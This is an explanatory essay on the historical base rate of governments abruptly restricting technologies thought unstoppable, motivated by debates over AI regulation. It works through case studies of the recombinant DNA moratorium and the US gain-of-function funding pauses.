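# How Often Governments Abruptly Restrict Technologies Thought Unstoppable

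## What counts as an abrupt restriction on an "unstoppable" technology

Governments have at various times banned, defunded or required licences for technologies that well-informed people had said nobody could stop. To forecast whether a new technology is unstoppable, one can argue about its economics and politics, or look at earlier technologies that people called unstoppable and count how many of them a government stopped or limited, and how suddenly. The result depends a good deal on what one counts, which makes counting harder than it sounds.

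Artificial intelligence has made this a practical question. In 2023, at the first of six US Senate subcommittee hearings on the oversight of AI, Senator Cory Booker said there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle". *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach 2026) collects this remark and several like it. In early June 2026, the US government put export controls on two new models from the AI company Anthropic within days of their launch, according to *Keeping Europe's Technological Choices Open* (Ballesteros and Lundblad 2026). This one example doesn't show how often governments abruptly restrict technologies thought unstoppable.

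### Base rates, triggers and notice

A *base rate* is how often an event has happened in a defined class of past cases. If health inspectors shut four of a town's 200 restaurants in a year, the base rate of closure is 2% a year. The 200 restaurants are the *reference class*, the set of cases judged similar enough to count together. A different class would give a different rate. If three of the four closures were among the town's ten sushi bars, the rate for sushi bars would be 30%, which is more relevant to someone who owns one.

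Suppose one of those closures follows eleven diners falling ill on 3 March. Their illness is the *trigger*, the dated event that officials name, or that the record shows, as the reason for acting when they did. The inspectors sign a closure order on 10 March, so the *trigger lag*, the time from the trigger to the first binding government act, is seven days. If they announce the order that day but let the kitchen trade until 31 March, the owner has three weeks' *notice*, the time from the announcement of a restriction to when it takes effect. A government can act soon after a trigger but give long notice, or delay for years and then impose a restriction overnight.

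### The coding rule

A *restriction* is a government act that forbids, halts, defunds or requires a licence for work on a technology, its sale or its use. It is *abrupt* if the first binding act came within twelve months of the trigger. The twelve-month cutoff is a convention, and a few cases are close enough to it to be arguable.

A government act counts as a restriction only if it binds grant-holders, companies or, under a treaty, other states that would otherwise have carried on. A voluntary halt by researchers does not count, though it may prompt a government to act. An announcement does not count until it binds somebody, and neither does a government's decision to drop its own project.

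Each case needs six entries. Germany's exit from nuclear power shows how they work. The facts come from the nuclear power study in *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI.

| Entry | What goes in it | Germany's nuclear exit |
|---|---|---|
| Thought unstoppable | A dated statement by an informed person, made before the restriction | Weak: an earlier coalition government had already chosen a slow phase-out, which Angela Merkel's government reversed |
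| Trigger | The event officials named, or the record shows | The Fukushima accident in Japan, March 2011 |
| First binding act | The first government act that obliges someone to stop, or to ask permission | The Merkel government's phase-out, 2011 |
| Legal route | Moratorium, funding pause, criminal ban, treaty, export licence or another | National legislation |
| Exemptions | What stayed legal | Plants with later closing dates ran on |
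| End | When the restriction lapsed or officials lifted it | Still in force when the last plants closed, April 2023 |

Germany easily passes the test for abruptness, with a lag of months, although the owners of the last plants had more than a decade's notice. The bigger problem is the top row, whether people thought the technology unstoppable. Germans had fought over nuclear power since the protests at Wyhl, and no new construction had started since 1982. The case is therefore good evidence that a government can turn quickly against an established industry, but poor evidence about technologies thought unstoppable.

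Italy's rejection of nuclear power was too slow to count as abrupt. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum about a year and a half later, in November 1987. By 1990 the country had shut all four of its plants, a more complete rejection than in most countries.

### Three senses of "unstoppable"

People who call a technology unstoppable can mean quite different things, and a restriction that proves one speaker wrong may leave another untouched.

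Some people who call a technology unstoppable mean that it is physically or commercially inevitable, because nature permits it and somebody will want it. The best-known version of this idea is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's technology completion conjecture. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg describes it as the claim that humanity will in time obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless research and development effectively cease. Sandberg's examples are the helicopter, which came centuries after Leonardo da Vinci imagined flight by airscrew, and Charles Babbage's mechanical calculator, which he envisioned in the 1820s and which engineers had mostly built by 1991.

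Those gaps are the difficulty for a forecaster. The conjecture covers the whole of history and sets no dates, so a ban that holds for fifty years is no evidence against it. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, presses this point against the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, whose book *The Coming Wave* holds that "proliferation is the default". Suleyman's own examples of failed containment include a Japan that shut out the world for almost 300 years and an Ottoman Empire without a printing press until 1727. Harrison asks how long the long run is supposed to be. (The Ottoman example is shaky for another reason: Sandberg finds scant evidence that there was ever a comprehensive ban on printing.)

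The commercial version is easier to test because it implies that people promptly pursue profitable ideas, which they often don't. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) gives penicillin as an example. Alexander Fleming noticed the mould's effect on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans a year at the time.

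The difference between "certain" and "likely" also matters for the coding. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) separates writers who hold that AI must transform society from those who think it probably will. It puts the computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who in 1983 published the first statement that a technological "singularity" was inevitable, in the stronger camp. Bostrom belongs in the weaker one, since he made the prospect depend on current trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible. Only the stronger claim is evidence that somebody thought a technology unstoppable, because even a forecast of 80% leaves room for a government to step in.

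Others mean that a technology is *too valuable to give up*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the senators that artificial general intelligence, AI able to match people across most tasks, would be worth at least $14 quadrillion, "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward". At the same hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal said of proposals to pause AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the moment to a gold rush. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of arguments about whether AI could speed up economic growth many times over, cites England, which tried to keep its industrial technologies from spreading abroad and failed to slow them meaningfully. The review also finds no compelling evidence that regulation could have done more than delay such shocks to production.

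On the other side, there is evidence that societies have passed up large benefits. Grace notes that the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed some 500,000 people a year worldwide. AI Impacts estimates that the United States could save $16 billion a year in direct costs if better-regulated nuclear plants took over a fifth of its electricity generation from coal. These examples show that value alone does not protect a technology. The benefits were smaller than in the English example, though, because neither a vaccine nor a cheaper power station could multiply a country's output tenfold. Few technologies could, so for this sense of "unstoppable" the historical record is bound to contain few of the cases people most want to learn from.

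The remaining sense is *impossible to enforce against*. William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the senators in 2023 that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", arguing that AI algorithms are public and that anyone can send software anywhere at the press of a button. A technology can become unstoppable in this sense over time. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists the developments that would make AI so: the spread of hardware, continued progress in algorithms, and the release of catastrophically dangerous models. Barnett thinks it may be impossible to know when a point of no return has arrived. Dally had treated that point as already past, but Barnett argued three years later that governments could still keep the option of restricting AI open if they acted soon.

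Sandberg's review of past bans suggests when the worry about enforcement is justified. Bans tend to hold where the technology needs large, expensive, visible infrastructure, where few people want it, or where one body both decides and enforces. They tend to fail where people have strong reasons to continue the work and can do it in small, cheap, hidden places, or where many parties are involved. None of the bans it covers was completely effective.

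Governments do, however, pass laws they struggle to enforce. Recreational drugs have drawn perhaps more legal attention than any other kind of crime, yet people everywhere still make and use them. A forecaster who assumed that governments would not ban drugs because they could not enforce the ban would have been wrong for decades. Whether a restriction happened is therefore recorded separately from whether it worked, and the base rate counts restrictions that happened, including those that failed.

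People seldom distinguish between these senses of "unstoppable," and many have a stake in whether a technology is unstoppable. Leach observes that the industry witnesses who called AI inevitable also called it fragile enough for strict rules to stall it. These claims can't both be entirely true. Such testimony is still evidence of what informed people said at the time, but a statement from someone with no commercial interest is stronger evidence.

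### Two existing collections

Two projects have gathered cases of technologies that people could have pursued but did not. One of them, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, looks for situations in which some actor could have expected substantial value from a technology but held back out of concern about harm to others. Its list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, was last updated in October 2023. It has three investigated cases and eleven that the group considers plausible but has not investigated, which range from chlorofluorocarbons and genetically modified crops to airships and dietary restrictions. Three more entries, including the "AI winters" when interest in the field collapsed, are under a looser heading.

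The cases investigated are geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Very little in these cases looks like a sudden government action.

Geoengineering here means spraying aerosols into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts' geoengineering study, also titled *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), estimates the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the global benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Mostly, other scientists held it back. Before 2006 a taboo limited publication to one or two papers a year; after a prominent journal editor broke it, the number passed fifty by 2009. Researchers have proposed two outdoor experiments since 2010 and carried out neither. Harrison reports that a Harvard advisory committee put one of them on hold about a month after Swedish environmental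 groups and the Saami Council objected. The decision was sudden, but it came from a university committee rather than a government. Jeffrey Heninger, who researched all three cases, notes in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that geoengineering is not explicitly illegal. The nearest thing to an abrupt government restriction was a minor one in Mexico, which Harrison reports banned such experiments in January 2023 after an American start-up released balloons there carrying less than ten grams of sulphur each.

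Challenge trials have been restricted more slowly, mostly by ethics review boards. The US law that created these boards dates from 1974, two years after newspapers exposed the Tuskegee syphilis study. The United States never banned nuclear power, but safety rules accumulated until reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those of the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Only other countries, most notably Germany, restricted nuclear power abruptly, in response to Fukushima.

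AI Impacts raises a doubt about the collection in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* It describes the benefits at stake as enormous but often spread across the public, so it is hard to name a company or ministry that was truly tempted. Restraint is less impressive if nobody stood to gain much. For example, a vaccine maker could not have captured the value of the lives that an earlier covid vaccine would have saved.

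Matthijs Maas, then a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, compiled a broader list of about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment after development, many of which still need proper investigation. The list includes subjective scores for how strong the restraint was and how well it would transfer to advanced AI. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the essay that introduces the survey, defines restraint as a decision to refrain indefinitely from developing a technology, or at least from deploying it. Unlike the AI Impacts project, the survey includes cases regardless of motive, whether concern about harm, cost, bureaucratic infighting or simple failure to notice an opportunity.

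Most of the essay's examples are of governments cancelling something they were paying for. The Soviet Union dropped OGAS, an early plan for something like an internet, and the US defence research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think". Edward Teller's ten-gigaton bomb was never built, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered produced no weapons. The exceptions include the Tokugawa shogunate's ban on firearms, which is the clearest domestic ban and lasted some 250 years, and the treaties that ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era. One would expect cancellations to be more common than bans for strategic technologies, because the state is usually the only customer and can end the work with a budget decision.

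Maas's essay also says that many contemporaries saw these developments as inevitable, which is the criterion in the top row of the coding table, but it gives no dated statements for individual cases. Neither collection requires a trigger or a first binding act. Both were compiled to find out whether restraint is possible, and a cancelled project is as useful for that as a criminal statute.

A worse problem for estimating a base rate is that both collections leave out technologies that people called unstoppable and nobody stopped. Maas warns that they also miss cases of restraint, because technologies nobody built leave few records. The collections are useful for finding cases, but they are not enough on their own to calculate a base rate.

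The dispute between Suleyman and Harrison shows how the choice of cases can determine the result. Suleyman compares AI with other general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the printing press, and finds that they always spread. Harrison objects that lone tinkerers developed many of those, whereas a handful of very rich companies build frontier AI amid a rivalry between states. He prefers cases that resemble AI in who is driving the technology and why people want to restrain it, and finds several successes, including nuclear weapons in Sweden and genetically modified crops in Europe. But he also looked for cases where protest might have made a difference, and spent only a few hours on each. Choosing cases this way will turn up many examples of restraint, just as Suleyman's general-purpose technologies were bound to include very few.

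## A moratorium begun by scientists: recombinant DNA, 1973 to 1976

Recombinant DNA is DNA joined from different sources, often different species. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes the method. An enzyme cuts open a plasmid, a small loop of bacterial DNA, and a piece of DNA from another cell, such as a frog's or a person's, attaches to the cut ends. Researchers put the loop into a bacterium, which copies the foreign piece every time it divides. The foreign piece makes up less than a thousandth of the bacterium's DNA.

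The first alarm was over an experiment that Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning in 1971. Berg wanted to splice DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. On 28 June Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned to object that such bacteria might give people cancer if they escaped. Berg consulted other colleagues and that autumn postponed the *E. coli* step. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991) gives the fullest account of these events. Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, from 1975 to 1981, so he is partly describing his own policy.

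### Two letters and a conference

By 1973 a newly isolated enzyme had made splicing DNA much easier. At the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, held in New Hampshire from 11 to 15 June, Herbert Boyer described using it to join two plasmids carrying resistance to different antibiotics. "Now we can combine any DNA," somebody called out. On the last morning the participants voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. The conference's chairs, Singer and Söll (1973), wrote the letter, warning that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public. They asked for a study committee but did not ask anyone to stop the experiments.

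The academy put Berg in charge. By then other laboratories were requesting plasmids, and some of them planned the very tumour-virus work Berg had given up. "I was really shocked," he recalled in Time's *Doomsday* (1977). His committee met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 17 April 1974 and released its letter on 18 July. In it, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

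- making plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not already have;
- linking DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself, such as a plasmid.

The eleven signatories conceded that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated". They also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

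That meeting was held at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975, with about 150 scientists, some 60 of them from outside the United States. On the third evening a panel of lawyers described the lawsuits and labour regulation the scientists might face, which according to Fredrickson made them more determined to settle the matter themselves. The organisers wrote a statement overnight. The next morning the participants agreed by a large majority to end the pause and continue the work with safeguards. Only four or five opposed the final text, among them James Watson, who had signed the letter calling for the pause.

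### Why biologists obeyed a letter

The request had no legal force and many biologists resented it, yet *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) describes the moratorium as "universally observed". The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* uses the same words. The letter provided for no inspections, so the claim relies on what biologists reported about themselves, though the field was so small and its members so talkative that a breach would have been hard to hide.

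The technique was only two years old. Researchers who wanted to use it depended on enzymes and plasmids that a few laboratories had developed, notably those of Boyer and his collaborator Stanley Cohen, who had both signed the letter. (By 1983, Talbot reports, thousands of laboratories were using the technique.) Most of the researchers were in the United States and relied on public funding. The NIH also funded some leading European work, including at the Pasteur Institute in Paris. Biologists knew that a funder could forbid research outright, because the US government had done so for fetal research in 1974.

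Reputation also gave scientists a reason to observe the moratorium. They earned credit for a discovery by publishing it first, so a secret experiment would have brought them little credit. Publishing an experiment that broke the moratorium would have exposed them to others in their field, who judged their grant applications and papers.

It also helped that the request was narrow and came with a meeting to review it. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, was already making plasmids of the first type. He stopped, and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter limits. The British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson was furious, partly because the version in *Nature* omitted a word, which made the letter seem to ban his long-standing research. A longer list of restricted experiments would presumably have angered more scientists.

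### Containment in place of a halt

The conference replaced the pause with containment rules. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) proposed matching the strength of containment to the estimated risk, with rules that started strict and changed as evidence came in. For instance, DNA from mammals and birds needed tighter containment than DNA from cold-blooded animals because it was more likely to hide viruses that infect people. A few experiments remained off limits, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens and cloning toxin genes.

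On 28 February 1975, the day after the conference ended, the new NIH advisory committee met for the first time and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The full guidelines followed on 23 June 1976. They combined physical barriers, graded P1 to P4, with biological ones, graded EK1 to EK3, and set the combination required for each kind of experiment.

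| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | The ordinary practices of a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain operations |
| P3 | Air flowing inward through the whole laboratory |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets, with scientists working through glove ports |
| EK1 | A harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, with approved plasmids or viruses |
| EK2 and EK3 | K-12 altered so that it would struggle to survive outside, for example by making it sensitive to sunlight and bile, with test data for the NIH to approve |

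NIH (1976) announced that the guidelines were "effective today" for its own laboratories and for its grantees and contractors, about 25,000 in all. It gave no formal advance notice, although the committee had debated drafts in public for months. The guidelines were stricter than the Asilomar terms, but they were not law, so a company spending its own money could ignore them. The Congressional Research Service (1982) explains that other federal agencies agreed to adopt them and could enforce them on researchers who took federal money.

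### Cambridge and Congress

On the day the NIH released its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan to build a P3 laboratory. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, a critic of Harvard, warned that something could crawl out of it "such as a Frankenstein". At a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 work. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), written by scientists who wanted a national halt, objected that the moratorium did not cover lower-level experiments. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* recounts that the council later extended the moratorium by three months.

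Meanwhile a citizens' board studied the question. The city manager, Sullivan (1976), had decided against appointing experts because the experts disagreed with each other. He chose nine residents, including a nun who worked at a hospital, a structural engineer and a former mayor. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended letting the research proceed. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977), passed 9–0 on 7 February, made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city, with a fine of $200 a day for violations. It also banned experiments that needed containment above P3 and EK2. Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that Vellucci proposed a total ban as an amendment, but it failed.

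Scientists worried that every town would write its own rules, and at first many of them wanted Congress to set a national standard. Members introduced 16 bills in 1977. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* describes the best known, Senator Edward Kennedy's, which would have created a federal commission that could license and inspect laboratories and fine scientists up to $10,000 a day. Six of the commission's eleven members would have been non-biologists, according to Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*. None of the bills reached the floor of either chamber.

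*The Recombinant DNA Act* (Zimmerman, 1978), a paper for the House health subcommittee, gives an insider's account of why the bills stalled. Nobody in Congress disputed the safety standards, which would have been the NIH's. The obstacles were amendments about procedure, scientists' fear of political control, and disagreement over whether federal rules should override stricter local ones. Universities lobbied hard for the override and environmental groups against it. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that Harvard withdrew its support from one bill when an amendment weakened the override provision. Officials also considered using an existing communicable disease law, which would have worked legally, but they disliked the precedent.

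The case for urgency was also weakening. In June 1977, participants at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. In December 1978 the NIH lowered the containment levels and exempted some experiments, then revised the guidelines about every three months. A simpler two-year bill also failed to become law, and from 1980 companies could register their work voluntarily. Berg and Singer report that by 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated.

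### Coding the case

The NIH's interim rules count as a restriction because they forbade some experiments and set conditions on others. The scientists' pause of July 1974 was voluntary, so it does not count.

| Entry | Recombinant DNA in the United States |
|---|---|
| Thought unstoppable | Weak: the clearest statement dates from August 1976, after the NIH had acted |
| Trigger | The Berg letter, released 18 July 1974 |
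| First binding act | NIH interim rules, 28 February 1975 |
| Legal route | Conditions on research grants |
| Exemptions | Privately funded work; most experiments, given suitable containment |
| End | Eased from December 1978; parts of the Asilomar terms still in force in 1991 |

On this reading the trigger lag is a little over seven months and the restriction is abrupt, but other readings are defensible. Counting from the Gordon Conference makes the lag 20 months. If the advisory committee's interim rules weren't binding, the restriction began with the guidelines of June 1976, 23 months after the letter. The NIH's own chronology begins with the scientists' call of 1974, which favours the letter as the trigger, but the case is borderline and a count should flag it as such. The restriction is also odd because scientists had already stopped two types of experiment, and the government's first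 act on those was to partly reopen them.

France may have moved faster. Fredrickson reports in a footnote that a French state research funder, reviewing grants in the summer of 1974, imposed a moratorium like the one the Americans had proposed. If so, a government turned the voluntary request into a funding pause within weeks, forty years before the US pause on certain virus experiments. The evidence is thin, consisting of a magazine report and one participant's recollection.

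The Cambridge vote of July 1976 may not have imposed a binding ban overnight, since Time reports that Harvard and MIT agreed to stop "at the council's request". The first clearly binding act was the ordinance, seven and a half months after the first hearing. The ordinance counts as abrupt under the rule, though it covered one city and let most of the research resume.

The top row is the weakest case. In August 1976 the biologist Clifford Grobstein wrote an article for *A New Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, a page of opinion pieces in the Los Angeles Times. Witnesses and senators would apply the same image to AI in 2023. Grobstein asked what good it would do for Cambridge to control Harvard "if New Haven ignores Yale". He argued that nobody could enforce a ban, because the technique was cheap and did not need great sophistication, and the Soviet Union might encourage what the United States prohibited.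 But he also welcomed the guidelines as a holding operation, so he evidently thought some restraint possible. So did the geneticist Norton Zinder, who told Berg's committee in April 1974 that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments.

### Later verdicts and mirror life

Berg and Singer judged in 1995 that the caution had been worthwhile. Researchers had done millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health, and scientists' openness had helped them avoid a restrictive national law. Watson came to see the moratorium as "a silly emotional response", Distillations reports. Anderson complained that hardly anyone at Asilomar had handled dangerous germs. The pause also had a drawback that the scientists had not foreseen. Bob Neer, a Cambridge resident who later helped write the city's rules for companies, told Cambridge Day (2026) that people took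 it as an admission of guilt.

Other critics thought the conference was too narrow. Science for the People had sent the participants an open letter saying that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the work alone, but they never formally discussed it. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign site GMWatch (2025), wrote that the agenda excluded ethics and "possible abuses of the research". Berg and Singer reply that the organisers deliberately left ethics out because time was short and the applications were still speculative. That reply is weaker on security than on ethics. On the same Los Angeles Times page as Grobstein, the psychologist L. Douglas DeNike pointed out that the basic materials were commercially available and that the NIH guidelines included no particular precautions against theft or biological warfare.

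In 2008 Berg doubted that such a meeting could work again. In an essay quoted in InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering*, he wrote that a meeting on contentious subjects would end in "acrimony and policy stagnation". The fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar, in February 2025, was a partial test of this. It drew 300 people from six continents, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, and this time the programme included biological weapons, according to the Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference*. The participants published 27 statements, which they called entreaties. Each needed 30 named supporters, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, so an entreaty could be published with the support of only a tenth of the participants.

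Mirror life was among the subjects. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and natural life builds its proteins from only one of them. Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, which natural enzymes appear unable to read or break down. A whole microbe built this way might therefore evade the body's defences, and dozens of researchers have published a warning against making one. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) reports a discussion that criticised the first Asilomar as exclusionary and preferred Cambridge's ordinance as a model, on the grounds that consistent rules had attracted the biotechnology company Biogen. (Having Harvard and MIT next door presumably helped.)

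Biosafety Now's *Spineless again*, a hostile account of the 2025 meeting, says that participants agreed about the threat from mirror life but reached no consensus on dangerous pathogens, AI or synthetic cells. It calls it absurd to unite against a future organism while disagreeing about viruses already in laboratory freezers. The events of 1974 would lead us to expect this split, since scientists then found it easiest to stop work that few of them had started.

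## Withholding research money: gain-of-function experiments since 2014

Research on existing viruses is harder to restrict than research on mirror life, because many scientists have built careers on it. The US government still abruptly stopped some gain-of-function experiments in October 2014 by withholding money, and it did so again in 2025.

The experiments are a kind of *gain-of-function research*. A list of questions and answers from the U.S. Government (2014) defines the term broadly as any modification that gives a biological agent new or enhanced activity, which would include engineering a bacterium to make insulin. The political dispute is about a much smaller set of experiments that could make a dangerous pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. Supporters think this work can help prevent pandemics by showing which natural strains to watch and helping scientists prepare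 vaccines. Opponents fear that a modified pathogen could cause a pandemic if it escaped in an accident or was stolen.

### The H5N1 dispute

The argument about gain-of-function experiments became public in 2011, over two NIH-funded studies in which teams in Wisconsin and the Netherlands made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it from birds but hardly ever passed from one person to another, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). Critics worried that the new versions might escape and that others might misuse the published results.

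In January 2012 leading flu researchers declared a voluntary halt. They first promised 60 days, but Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* reports that the halt lasted about a year. Because it was voluntary, like the pause before Asilomar, it does not count as a restriction. The government's 2012 policy for overseeing research open to misuse did not stop the experiments. If the H5N1 dispute triggered the 2014 pause, the government took almost three years to respond.

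### Three accidents and a pause

A better candidate is the series of laboratory accidents that came to light in the summer of 2014. In June the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, disclosed that it might have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax. On 1 July a government scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a storage room on the NIH campus. Later that month the CDC admitted that one of its laboratories had sent out a sample of mild flu virus contaminated with H5N1.

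None of these accidents involved a gain-of-function experiment, but NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) attributes the pause to "the recent series of laboratory biosafety incidents" at government facilities. Officials presumably reasoned that if such well-equipped laboratories could mishandle anthrax, they could also mishandle an enhanced flu virus.

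The White House announced the pause on 17 October 2014, about four months after the CDC's first disclosure. The pause took effect immediately. The news surprised many researchers and left them unsure how to proceed, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*.

### How a funding pause works

The announcement by the U.S. Government (2014) named all influenza viruses, even seasonal strains, and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe respiratory diseases. It covered experiments that researchers could reasonably expect to make one of these viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. Computer modelling, work on isolated genes and most testing of natural viruses could continue.

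A government can stop research this way because it pays for the work, but its control depends on the type of agreement. It made contractors stop at once, but could only ask grant-holders, who already had money in hand, to pause voluntarily. The NIH would not release any new or continuation funding for the work. A laboratory could therefore have carried on legally until it needed its next instalment. The NIH kept accepting applications for such experiments, and reviewers scored them as usual.

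The NIH's infectious disease institute began by sending 18 letters to 14 institutions. The pause eventually covered 21 projects, ten of which later won exemptions, NIH director Francis Collins told reporters in 2017 (*U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*, Scientific American). To grant an exemption, the head of the funding agency had to determine in writing that the research was "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security". By late December 2014, the NIH had let certain MERS and flu studies restart (Root, *NIH Resumes MERS, Flu Studies*, 2014).

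Officials also had to decide which experiments fitted the definition, and one decision became notorious. In May 2016, 19 months into the pause, NIH (2016) told EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, that its grant for studying bat coronaviruses might include research covered by the pause. Some of that work took place at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. The NIH reportedly concluded that the project did not meet the criteria. Critics argue that it did, while defenders reply that the altered virus was no more transmissible than the original, since both could infect human cells.

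Privately funded research continued because the White House had no money to withhold from it. Officials could only encourage researchers without federal funding to join the pause. The consulting firm Gryphon Scientific estimated in 2023 that about a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector, though nobody seems to know how much of that is gain-of-function work. The pause also affected foreign research funded by the US. Ron Fouchier, the Dutch virologist behind one of the H5N1 studies, had to shelve proposals that US officials had already approved, but foreign laboratories with their own funding could ignore the pause.

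These gaps resulted from acting quickly. The government could withhold its own money by executive decision, but it would have needed a new law or some existing regulatory power to stop private experiments.

### A one-year review that took three

The government planned to have a new policy within a year. Its biosecurity advisory board would take six months to consult scientists and make recommendations, and officials would then spend three months writing the policy. The board reported in May 2016. The White House issued guidance in January 2017, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the NIH's parent department, published its framework that December. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause on 19 December, after 38 months. The pause had no expiry date and was to last until a new policy existed,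 so every delay in the review prolonged it.

The advisory board had found that these studies could benefit public health but carried significant risks. According to slides by NIH official Wolinetz, it recommended an extra review at department level before anyone funded them. The 2017 framework assigned this review to a panel of senior HHS officials, who would ask whether a proposal was scientifically sound, whether a safer experiment could answer the question equally well, and whether the benefits justified the risks. The framework covered more research than the pause had, because it applied to any pathogen that researchers might enhance into a pandemic threat, but it allowed the research to proceed case by case.

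Collins called the change "just a way of regularizing the process" and did not consider it particularly significant. Officials had still not decided what to do with a handful of the flu and MERS studies halted in 2014, according to UW–Madison's *NIH lifts 3-year ban on funding risky virus studies*. HHS was the only department to set up such a review, and it kept its assessments confidential, so it is hard to judge how strict the panel was.

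### Too blunt or too weak

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, had called the 2014 pause "really excellent news". He thought that the framework that replaced it was only a small step forward, and that the experiments had done almost nothing to prepare the world for a pandemic and could start one by accident, most likely through human error. He wanted the moratorium to cover privately funded experiments too.

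Lipsitch also saw a loophole in the test for safer alternatives. Perhaps only a dangerous experiment can show whether a certain bird flu could evolve to spread among people. A proposal to study that question would then pass the test because it has no safer alternative. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, objected that the framework did not explicitly require the benefits to outweigh the risks.

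Other scientists thought the government was holding up work that the world needed. Samuel Stanley, who chaired the biosecurity advisory board, argued that evolution would produce enhanced flu strains whatever laboratories did, and that researchers had to stay ahead of it. In interviews published by Pandora Report (2024), researchers also described pauses as extremely disruptive, especially for young scientists. Several laboratory heads would no longer put trainees on gain-of-function projects, in case another pause delayed their degrees. A pause could also ruin a small, specialised laboratory that could not switch to other work as a large one could.

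These researchers had an obvious interest in avoiding another pause, but their worry about trainees is believable, because a doctoral student can't easily wait three years for a review that was supposed to take one.

Each side can cite the ten exemptions as evidence. They suggest that the original definition covered research that officials themselves considered urgent. But almost half the projects on the list got their money before the pause ended, a poor result for anyone who thought the whole category too dangerous to fund. The Congressional Research Service also raises the concern that restrictions could push researchers towards private institutions or countries with looser rules. That is plausible, but the 2014 pause covered only 21 projects, so any such movement would be hard to detect.

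### Why COVID-19 brought no quick halt

The federal government paused funding within four months of the 2014 accidents, which killed nobody. It did not order another general halt until May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak of COVID-19, which killed millions of people and which some blamed on a laboratory.

The most important difference is probably that nobody could establish the cause of COVID-19, whereas in 2014 the agencies had admitted their own mistakes. In 2021 a group of scientists was still asking investigators to take both natural and laboratory origins seriously. In December 2024 the Republican majority on a House subcommittee concluded that the virus had probably come from a laboratory or research accident, while the Democratic minority considered both explanations still plausible. A government could have halted the research as a precaution, but any official who gave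 COVID-19 as the reason would have entered that dispute.

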